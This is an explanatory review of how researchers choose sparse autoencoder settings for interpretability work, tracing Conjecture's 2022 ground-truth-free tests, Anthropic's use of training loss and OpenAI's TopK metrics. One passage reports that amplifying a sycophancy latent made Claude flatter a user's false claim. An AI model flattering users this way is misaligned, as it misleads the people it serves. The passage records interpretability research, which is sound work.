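# Choosing training runs and settings for sparse autoencoders when the true features are unknown

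## What a sparse autoencoder is and what must be chosen to train one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It reconstructs that activity using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or the name of a country. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have fitted them to language models ranging from a one-layer model to GPT-4.

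Training an SAE requires choosing several settings, and different settings produce different units. On a real model, nobody knows the right units, so nobody can check which settings produce them.

### Superposition

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. Each number belongs to one neuron. Studying a layer by finding which inputs make each neuron's number large mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

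The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. Under the standard assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

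A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Directions that are only nearly at right angles interfere, meaning that a reading along one also picks up a little of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores only their difference, $f_1 - f_2$, which is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. When both are present, they cancel and both look absent. If each is present independently on 5% of inputs, this error occurs on one input in 400. The reading has to be nonlinear, keeping the positive part and dropping the rest, because no linear reading recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however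 rare the two are.

Trained networks do learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon.

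A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each sit on their own neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the feature directions remain orthogonal. With or without superposition, one should look for directions instead of neurons. If superposition is common, one should also look for more directions than there are neurons.

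### The autoencoder

An SAE does this in two steps. Write $h$ for an activation of the model, $z$ for the list of the SAE's unit values and $\hat h$ for the copy of $h$ that it produces:

$$z = \sigma\big(E(h - b) + a\big), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b$$

The first equation is the encoder. Its matrix $E$ has one row per unit, $a$ and $b$ are learned offsets, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $D$, weighted by the entries of $z$. Each unit, together with its condition for firing and the direction it adds to the output, is called a latent. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. The word "feature" refers only to what the model represents, because the latents may not match the features.

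Width normally exceeds the number of dimensions, often by a lot. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + w\,S(z)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, and its weight $w$ is the sparsity coefficient. If activity were not limited, an SAE this wide could copy $h$ without separating anything. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, averaged over many inputs.

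Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of active latents, which would be the natural choice for $S$, because that number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The main types of SAE differ in how they deal with this problem.

| Type | Which latents stay on | What the trainer sets | Resulting L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | all with a positive value; the loss charges $w$ times the sum of the values | $w$ | unknown until training has run |
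| TopK | the $k$ largest on each input | $k$ | $k$ on every input |
| BatchTopK | the $n \times k$ largest across a batch of $n$ inputs | $k$ | $k$ on average, varying by input |
| JumpReLU | all above a learned threshold, one per latent; the loss charges $w$ for each active latent | $w$ | unknown until training has run |

JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents, and it is trained with an approximate gradient because of its discontinuities. With BatchTopK, the latents active on one input depend on the other inputs in the batch, so Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the batch rule after training with a single fixed threshold. Their SAE used one latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

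Setting L0 through a coefficient takes trial and error. To train JumpReLU SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents on GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the coefficients for the same targets were 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001, so a value that works on one model is a poor guide for another. TopK and BatchTopK don't require this search, but the trainer must still choose $k$.

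### Shrinkage under the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty has a side effect that the others avoid: it charges for how strongly a latent fires, and not just for whether it fires. Suppose a single latent has to rebuild the number 2, and the penalty weight is 1. An answer $x$ then costs

$$(x - 2)^2 + x$$

The perfect copy, $x = 2$, has a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. The loss is lowest at $x = 1.5$, where its slope $2(x - 2) + 1$ is zero and its value is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. An SAE trained perfectly under this loss therefore reconstructs 2 as 1.5.

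For a contribution $c$ and a penalty weight $w$, the loss is $(x - c)^2 + wx$, where $x$ is the latent's value. The loss is lowest at $x = c - w/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $w/2$, because a latent's value cannot be negative. All contributions above $w/2$ shrink by the same amount, so weaker ones lose a larger fraction of their size. With $w = 1$, a contribution of 10 becomes 9.5, a contribution of 1 becomes 0.5, and a contribution of 0.4 becomes zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives the same rule up to a factor for the number of dimensions.

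The rule is exact for a latent whose direction has length one and is orthogonal to the directions of the other latents active on the input. When directions overlap, the amounts change because one latent can partly replace another. Fixing the length also matters because training could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every direction.

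Shrinkage also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs, then solved again for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. On average, the values rose in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) address shrinkage by using one part of the encoder to determine whether a latent fires and another to estimate how strongly, so that the penalty can apply to the first part alone.

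Besides shrinking values, the L1 penalty seems to produce a worse dictionary, and the shrinkage is probably not the main harm. Correcting the shrunken values closed only part of the reconstruction gap that Gao and colleagues saw between L1 and TopK. For the gated design, Shi and colleagues report that most of the gain came from better directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage.

### Five choices and no answer key

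Apart from the type of SAE, the trainer has to choose

- the sparsity, through $k$ or $w$;
- the width;
- the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data;
- the amount of training;
- the checkpoint, that is, which of the copies saved along the way to keep.

The suite of SAEs that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released with *SAEBench* (2025) covers seven types of SAE, three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six levels of sparsity with L0 from about 20 to about 640, on one layer in each of two models. That makes more than 200 SAEs, so a researcher studying one of those layers has to choose from more than 100.

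The trainer also can't settle these choices one at a time. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its loss levels off grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.65 on GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore requires about 50 to 60% more tokens. If two SAEs of different widths are trained on the same number of tokens, their results may differ simply because the wider one needs more training.

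Someone training a network to spot tumours in scans must make much the same choices, including the network's size, the random seed and when to stop training. They can then test each trained network on held-out scans that doctors have labelled, and keep the most accurate one. Doing the same for SAEs would require activations labelled with the features truly present in each, and anyone who had those labels would have little need for an SAE.

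Measuring reconstruction error on held-out activations catches an SAE that has merely memorised its training data, but accurate reconstruction is not the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary using one latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, and we would learn nothing from it.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a substitute for test loss but reported finding nothing satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. It could score runs with hundreds of latents active at once better than sparser ones, and it did not generally correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they examined latents by hand, checked how often each one fired, watched the reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models.

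Toy models are the exception, because their true features are known. A researcher can invent a set of directions, mix them into artificial activations, train an SAE on the mixtures and check whether it recovers the directions. This is a fair test of the method on data of that kind, but it is hard to tell whether a real model's activations resemble that data without knowing the real features.

### The common proxies

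On real models, researchers can't measure how well a dictionary matches the true features, so they use proxy metrics. None of these guarantees a good dictionary, and several have misled researchers.

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the activations and the SAE's copy. Explained variance restates it as a share: if the error is a fifth of what one would get by always guessing the average activation, the SAE explains 80% of the variance.
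- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means predictions as good as the original model's, and 0 means predictions as bad as with the activation set to zero. If the model's loss is 3 normally, 10 with zeros and 3.7 with the copy, the score is 0.9.
- L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. It is a setting as much as a result, but researchers often read a low value at a given error as a mark of quality.
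- Dead latents never fire on the data, and a large share of them means wasted width. In practice one needs a cutoff, and Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens of silence.
- The automated interpretability score comes from a language model. It gets a description of a latent, usually one that a language model wrote after seeing texts on which the latent fires, and has to predict where else the latent will fire. The score is its success rate.
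- Sparse probing takes a concept for which labelled examples exist, such as the language of a text, and tests how well a handful of latents, sometimes just one, can tell the examples apart.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Another kind of proxy tests whether two dictionaries contain the same directions. The basic measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Latents come in no particular order, so one must first decide which directions to compare.

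Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) pairs each direction in one dictionary with its nearest counterpart in the other and averages the similarities. Two directions may share a counterpart. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not allow that. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it as the average similarity, ignoring sign, under the best possible one-to-one matching:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left|\cos(a_i, b_j)\right|$$

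Here $M$ ranges over all ways of pairing off the directions, and $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

A small example shows how far the two can differ. Three true features are at right angles to each other, and an SAE has three latents. The first latent points halfway between features 1 and 2, and the other two are exact copies of feature 3.

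| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Matching each feature to its nearest latent gives scores of 0.71, 0.71 and 1, for an MMCS of 0.80. Matching each latent to its nearest feature gives 0.71, 1 and 1, for an MMCS of 0.90. The one-to-one matching can use the blended latent and the duplicated feature only once each, so its pairs score 0.71, 1 and 0, and the MCC is 0.57. The SAE has recovered one feature out of three. MCC penalises both blends and duplicates, whereas MMCS penalises blends less when computed from the features and duplicates less when computed from the latents. When one dictionary is wider than the other, though, MCC leaves the surplus directions out of the average, so duplicates among them do not lower the score.

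Song and colleagues use MCC on synthetic data to compare an SAE's directions with those that generated the data, which directly measures how well the SAE recovered them. On a real model, the true directions are unknown, so they can only compare the SAE with another one, such as one trained from a different seed. A high score then shows that the two SAEs learned similar directions, but both could be wrong in the same way.

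## The 2022 attempt to find the right settings without knowing the features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early attempt to choose an SAE's settings for a model whose features nobody knows. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, looked for signs that accompanied good recovery of those features, and then checked for the same signs in SAEs trained on a small language model. Most of them did not appear. The results still led to an estimate of how many features the model had, which Sharkey later regretted publishing.

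### Recovering known features

The synthetic features were 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of about five of them, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some features fired much more often than others. The Conjecture team also correlated the features' probabilities of firing. But a reader pointed out, and Sharkey agreed, that once those probabilities are fixed, the presence of one feature gives no information about whether another is present. Features in real models almost certainly occur together, so the synthetic data may have been easier to separate.

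The team trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and scored them by MMCS, averaged over the true features. With 512 latents, the SAEs recovered the features well when the sparsity coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too many latents fired below that range, and too few fired above it. The team could not have found the range from reconstruction error alone, because SAEs with too small a coefficient reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly.

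Having too many latents did less harm than having too few. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered nearly all the features. However, the score is an average over the features, so at least 3,584 of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 have no effect on it.

Wider dictionaries also seemed to need larger coefficients, so the team concluded that one had to search over both settings at once. Most of this came from how they wrote the loss. With $\alpha$ for the coefficient and $n$ for the width, it was

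$$\frac{1}{256}\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i z_i$$

Multiplying through by 256 puts this in the usual form, with a penalty weight of $w = 256\,\alpha/n$. This weight is $\alpha/2$ for 512 latents and $\alpha/16$ for 4,096. Keeping $w$ the same at 4,096 latents therefore requires an $\alpha$ eight times as large, so the good range of 0.03 to 0.3 becomes 0.24 to 2.4.

Dividing the penalty by the dictionary width $n$ only weakens it on the latents that fire, because surplus latents that stay at zero add nothing to the sum. Sharkey first defended the division as a way to keep the penalty term from growing with the dictionary, but later called the choice "pretty silly". In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* confirmed that the apparent link between width and coefficient followed a constant ratio of the first to the second. Without the division,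 one coefficient worked for a broad range of widths.

### Three tests that need no ground truth

For use on real models, the team proposed three substitutes for this score and checked each on the synthetic data.

The simplest method was to count dead latents. While a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, each latent can reduce the error, so training keeps it in use. Once every feature has a latent, another one brings little benefit, and the sparsity penalty tends to stop it from activating. Dead latents should therefore start to appear when the width passes the number of features. In the synthetic data, they almost never appeared at 512 latents or fewer, but they did appear in wider dictionaries and at high coefficients. The widest dictionary with no dead latents had 512 latents, which is the correct width. The highest coefficient at which it had none was 0.177, which is inside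 the good range.

The team also looked at how the loss changed as they raised the sparsity coefficient. If the latents match the features, the data can't be described much more sparsely, so the losses should stay nearly flat under a moderate increase in the penalty. Past some point, leaving features out gives a lower total loss than including them, and the reconstruction error jumps. A dictionary that is too small has no flat stretch, because any extra sparsity worsens the reconstruction. In the synthetic data, the reconstruction error and the sparsity loss each had a flat stretch, and recovery was good where the two overlapped. The overlap identified the right coefficient when the width was already right. To find the width as well, the team put the logarithms of both losses on a common scale and added them, but they had trouble identifying the right width from the result.

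For the remaining test, they compared dictionaries with each other. A dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries trained separately should agree only if both are right. The team measured agreement by MMCS, averaged over the latents of the smaller dictionary. For data with 512 features, their reasoning runs as follows:

| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Expected agreement |
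|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | another with 512 | the highest possible, since both hold the true features |
| 256 latents | 512 | lower, since the small one has to blend features |
| 512 latents | 1,024 | about the highest possible, since the average ignores the larger one's surplus latents |
| 1,024 latents | 2,048 | fairly high, but the smaller one's surplus latents match nothing |

Agreement between each dictionary and all the larger ones should peak at the right width and coefficient. The team reported that it did, but in their plot the highest agreement seems to be at 256 latents, half the right width, and a coefficient of about 0.18.

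The weak point is the second row of the table. A dictionary that is too small can learn the 256 most common features exactly and ignore the rest, instead of blending features. Each of its latents then has a perfect match in the larger dictionary, so a dictionary missing half the features can score as well as a complete one. The team mentioned in passing that a small dictionary might learn only the most common features, but did not draw this conclusion. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, for suitably well-behaved data, dictionaries that are too small approximately recover some of the true features, starting with the most common. Agreement between dictionaries is then evidence that the latents are right, but is little help in judging how many features are missing.

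### The estimate of 100,000 features

The team next applied the tests to a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia. Its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, has 256 dimensions. According to their account of the method, they trained the SAEs on the model's MLP activations. The MLP is the part of each layer that contains its 1,024 neurons.

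None of the tests gave the pattern seen in the synthetic data:

- No dead latents appeared, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 latents.
- The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and was flat over a wide range of coefficients at about 32,000, but it had no clear peaks.
- Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. A faint band of higher values ran towards the larger widths, and it was unclear whether it ended before 102,400.

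If dead latents appear once the width exceeds the number of features, and none appeared at 102,400, then the model has more than 102,400 features. This estimate would mean over 400 features for each dimension of the residual stream, or 100 for each neuron in the MLP. The team noted that this would not be absurd, since the model's vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens. They called the evidence very weak and tentative, and listed other explanations, including noise in the activations and SAEs that had not finished training.

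They nevertheless reasoned that, if the estimate was right, extracting the features of the largest models might take more compute than training those models had. That made building models without superposition look more attractive. The count of dead latents therefore affected both how they understood the model and which research they thought was worth pursuing.

Sharkey later regretted giving a specific number, because many people seemed to read too much into it despite the caveats. Dividing the penalty by dictionary width was probably part of the problem. At the same $\alpha$, the penalty is 200 times weaker for a dictionary of 102,400 latents than for one of 512, and a penalty that weak does little to make surplus latents die. The team tried a range of coefficients, though, so the division may not explain the whole result.

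Sharkey also strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. The team had collected about 15 million activations, or roughly 150 for each latent in the largest dictionary. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* reports that Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, over 500 times as much data. Short training would also make low agreement unsurprising, since the latents would not yet have settled on the same directions.

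### What changed in 2023

In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides posted in April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison on a much smaller model. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions and each MLP layer had 64 neurons. This time the plots for the model looked much more like those for the synthetic data. They very tentatively estimated that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. From a sample labelled by hand, they estimated that about 600 were easy to describe. One latent fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on Greek letters. Others in the sample looked polysemantic, including one that fired both on "Eqs" and on fragments of words for parts of the brain.

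They suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. But they had changed the synthetic data as well as the model. The new data had eight features per dimension instead of two, and the features' frequencies followed a power law instead of falling off exponentially. Either change could have brought the plots closer together. The new estimate is also for a different model, so it can't directly correct the old estimate.

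The June 2023 replication is a better test of training length. Its model had a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer. With more training, agreement between dictionaries rose, and noticeably more latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But average agreement rose so slowly that it was unclear whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge. Undertraining therefore probably explained part of the low agreement, but perhaps not all of it.

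The replication also found that similarities clustered around two values, one near 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4, the range expected for random directions. An average of 0.4 could therefore come from a dictionary in which every latent matches poorly, or from one in which a seventh of the latents match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.3. The Conjecture team had reported only averages, so their low scores do not show that the dictionaries had nothing in common.

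*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* followed this up with six dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, trained on the same small model. The latents with similarities below 0.5 had almost the same distribution as random vectors. In the dictionary of 256 latents, all but 7 scored above 0.5 when matched against a larger dictionary. In the one with 4,096 latents, fewer than a quarter clearly agreed. The number of agreeing latents grew with width, although their share fell. Choosing the width with the highest average agreement here would mean picking the smallest dictionary and losing latents that larger dictionaries find repeatedly.

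Discarding the latents in a wide dictionary that do not recur in another dictionary removes some good latents along with the bad ones, because a missing match can mean that the other SAE overlooked a feature. In July 2023, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* used agreement in roughly this way on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. This seemed to work at first because most of the latents with low agreement fired fewer than ten times on 500,000 tokens. But other dictionaries, trained later on more data, had more latents that looked meaningful but had no counterpart in the other dictionary. Song and colleagues later proposed agreement between seeds, instead of widths, as a general proxy for dictionary quality.

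The test based on the flat stretch in the loss held up less well, and Sharkey and colleagues marked it as deprecated in their slides. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues no longer divided the penalty by the width, and they looked at how the error and the number of active latents changed with the coefficient. The trade-off was smooth, with no bump or knee to mark a best value. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but noted that confirming it would take many more experiments. If they are right, the agreement test also loses its premise, because more than one dictionary can be correct.

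After the Conjecture report, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) still described the choice of width as "non-obvious" and proposed the total-information measure that Bricken and colleagues later found unsatisfactory on a real model. The measure had picked out the true number of features in 32-dimensional synthetic data, but like Conjecture's tests, it had worked where the answer was already known.

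Dead latents gave the most erratic results. On the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found that in some dictionaries with only twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to interpret. By the Conjecture team's reasoning, this would mean that the layer has fewer features than neurons, whereas the earlier estimate was over 100 features per neuron. The difference between the models probably doesn't explain this gap. Cunningham and colleagues also kept more latents alive just by giving the SAE's encoder and decoder separate weights, which cannot change how many features the model has.

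Later work traced many of these deaths to the way training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In some models, a few dimensions of the activations are large on every input. A latent that starts out pointing away from the average activation then never fires, so it gets no gradient and cannot learn. Subtracting the average activation before training eliminated the deaths in every model tested.

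## Training loss as the selection criterion, 2023 to 2024

When Bricken and colleagues published their SAEs for a one-layer language model in October 2023, they had no single number that distinguished good runs from bad ones. By May 2024, their team at Anthropic was using the training loss to plan its runs, including one with 34 million latents. The team still chose the sparsity coefficient by inspecting the latents, because losses at different coefficients are not comparable.

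### Judging runs by eye

Bricken and colleagues stopped ranking runs by total information because it did not track interpretability. The measure adds the information needed to describe which latents fire, and how strongly, to the information needed to describe the remaining error. Extra active latents therefore improve the score whenever they reduce the error enough, but a token described by hundreds of latents is hard to interpret.

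The signals the team used instead had no clear threshold for success. Some latents made sense only after closer study. The team found it extremely useful to know how many latents were alive and how often each fired, but did not fully understand what the distribution of firing rates should look like. They also decided how much to train partly on impressions, because latents looked "sharper" with more data.

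The runs differed in width and in the L1 coefficient. The team published 90 dictionaries and did most of its detailed analysis on one with 4,096 latents. Some of the best evidence for that dictionary came from the latents' effects on the model's output, which are a separate check because an SAE learns only from activations. One latent fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The team also trained an SAE on a second model with a different random seed, and found a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first latent's. These checks support individual latents, which the team had picked because they were easy to analyse, but they help little in deciding whether another width or coefficient would have been better.

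### The loss as a "useful proxy"

In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team reported that the training loss had turned out to be a "useful proxy" for the quality of a dictionary. Its usual loss was

$$\text{MSE} + 5 \times \text{L1}$$

where L1 is the sum of the latents' values. With one number to minimise, the team could compare widths and training lengths as it would for any other neural network. It also used the loss to revise its training recipe. It generally welcomed a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or one that made training simpler at about the same loss. The team acknowledged that this work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about".

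The training loss can't be used to choose its own penalty coefficient. For any SAE, a larger coefficient means a larger loss, so the lowest achievable loss also rises with the coefficient. In the earlier example of a single latent rebuilding the number 2, the lowest loss is 1.75 with a coefficient of 1, about 0.94 with a coefficient of 0.5, and 0 with no penalty. Someone who picked the coefficient with the lowest loss would always pick zero. Scoring every SAE with the same coefficient, such as 5, doesn't solve the problem, because the SAE trained with a coefficient of 5 was trained to minimise that exact score and should therefore do best.

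Anthropic therefore selected the coefficients that gave the most useful latents for later interpretability work. This left the coefficient to the researchers' judgment, although it has a large effect on the result. The team's figures for small models show how large, with 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps in every run:

| Activations | Coefficient | L0 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
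| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 0.983 |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 0.964 |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 0.914 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 0.968 |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 0.929 |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 0.884 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

On the one-layer model, raising the sparsity coefficient from 2 to 10 cuts L0 to a fifth and more than quadruples the reconstruction error. On the MLP of the four-layer model, the same change cuts L0 to a tenth. The team rescaled all activations so that a coefficient would have the same effect on models of different sizes, but a coefficient of 5 still gives L0 values from 33 to 70. No column in the table can be used to pick the best row, because a higher L0 always comes with a better reconstruction.

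Even at a fixed coefficient, two runs can have nearly equal losses but very different sparsity. Anthropic mentions a case in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed MSE and L1 by less than 1% but reduced L0, the average number of active latents per token, by 30%. The two runs used about the same compute, since compute is proportional to width times training steps.

This can happen because L1 adds up the strengths of latents instead of counting them. If ten latents fire at strength 1, L1 is 10. Five more latents at strength 0.02 raise L1 by only 1%, to 10.1, but they raise L0 from 10 to 15. Anthropic concluded that comparisons based on L0 need care. The example is also a reason to be cautious about the loss, especially for a team that cares about improvements of 1%. Researchers have since proved that an SAE with the wrong features can have a lower loss than one with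 the right features.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the loss to plan SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They relied on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs and used to predict larger ones. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fix the L1 coefficient at 5, and also fix the learning rate and batch size.
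2. Train SAEs with many combinations of width and number of steps.
3. For each compute budget, find the combination with the lowest loss.
4. Fit a curve to the best widths and another to the best numbers of steps, and extend both to larger budgets.
5. Try different learning rates at several budgets, and extend the trend in the best rate too.

The best width and the best number of training steps both grew approximately as power laws in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied each by its own roughly constant factor. Width grew somewhat faster than steps, so a larger budget should go slightly more towards extra latents than towards longer training.

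The team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. It used the scaling laws to set the number of training steps for the largest SAE. It also used them to narrow the range of learning rates, then chose the rate with the lowest loss. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The larger SAEs had lower losses, as the scaling laws had predicted.

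However, many of the added latents were dead:

| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE was eight times as wide as the middle one but had only about four times as many live latents. The team trusted the loss partly because dictionaries with low losses tended to have fewer dead latents, but here the loss fell while the share of dead latents rose. In April, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of latents died under its training recipe, so the problem had barely appeared in those earlier runs.

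Templeton and colleagues also tested the latents in other ways and found that some had striking effects on the model. When they set a latent for sycophantic praise to five times its highest observed value, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that it was brilliant. This is good evidence that the latent affects flattery, but not that 5 was a good choice of sparsity coefficient. All three SAEs used that coefficient, so the team had no SAE with a different one to compare.

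They called the loss useful only given "a reasonable choice of the L1 coefficient", had little confidence that it was the best proxy, and did not know how to tell whether they had balanced error against sparsity well. They also worried that a poor dictionary might group concepts about AI or dishonesty in a misleading way, which could change some of their results, though they had seen no evidence of this. Unlike the Conjecture team, they did not estimate how many features the model had, but they thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

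The team had also tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off as a latent fires more strongly. This penalty is closer to counting active latents and shrinks strong activations less. It improved the proxy metrics but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons the team didn't know. When they tried it again later that year, the problem had disappeared. Their best guess was that other changes to the training recipe had fixed it, but they did not test which change was responsible. Whether better proxy metrics meant better latents therefore seemed to depend on other details of training.

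### What OpenAI measured besides the loss

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, avoided the sparsity coefficient by using TopK SAEs. For SAEs of width $n$ with $k$ active latents, trained on GPT-4, they fitted this law for the error after full training:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and the second is a floor that extra width doesn't lower. The floor is about 0.20 with $k=32$ and about 0.17 with $k=256$. Width helps more when more latents can fire, since doubling it reduces the first term by 11% with $k=32$ and by 16% with $k=256$.

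The law can predict the error for a given $n$ and $k$, but it can't be used to choose them, because increasing either one lowers the predicted error at any realistic width. It may also need refitting for each layer, since *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues fitted it at only one. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) studies how width and the variety of training data affect the loss, but it keeps sparsity fixed, so it doesn't establish which level of sparsity is best either.

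Gao and colleagues also questioned using reconstruction error to compare SAEs of different widths. They had followed Anthropic in choosing the best width for a given compute budget this way, but called the method "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A wider SAE can convey more information with the same number of active latents. Identifying one latent takes 15 bits in an SAE with 32,768 latents, but 24 bits in one with about 16 million. A wider SAE can therefore achieve lower error more easily, even if its latents are no better.

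They therefore measured four other things, mostly on GPT-2 Small:

- **Downstream loss** is the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's copy. In GPT-4, their 16-million-latent SAE scored 0.982 on loss recovered. That sounds nearly perfect, but the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Setting the activation to zero does so much damage that even a poor copy can get a high score.
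- **Probe loss** is sparse probing with a single latent, averaged over 61 labelled tasks. This is cheap to compute, but it depends on the researchers' guesses about which features the model has.
- **Explainability** tests whether a simple pattern of tokens predicts when a latent fires. It covers both the firings that the pattern misses and the matches on which the latent stays silent. The latter matter because a latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop" can otherwise get a good score for the overly broad explanation "stop". The method captures only very simple patterns.
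- **Ablation sparsity** measures how many output tokens are affected when one latent is switched off. Gao and colleagues expected a natural feature to affect relatively few.

These measures generally improved with width, which supports using wide SAEs. For $k$ below 512, the best value depends on which measure one cares about. Larger values made the latents harder to explain with token patterns, but gave better probe losses and made the effects of removing a latent sparser. Both benefits reversed at 512 active latents, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the activations.

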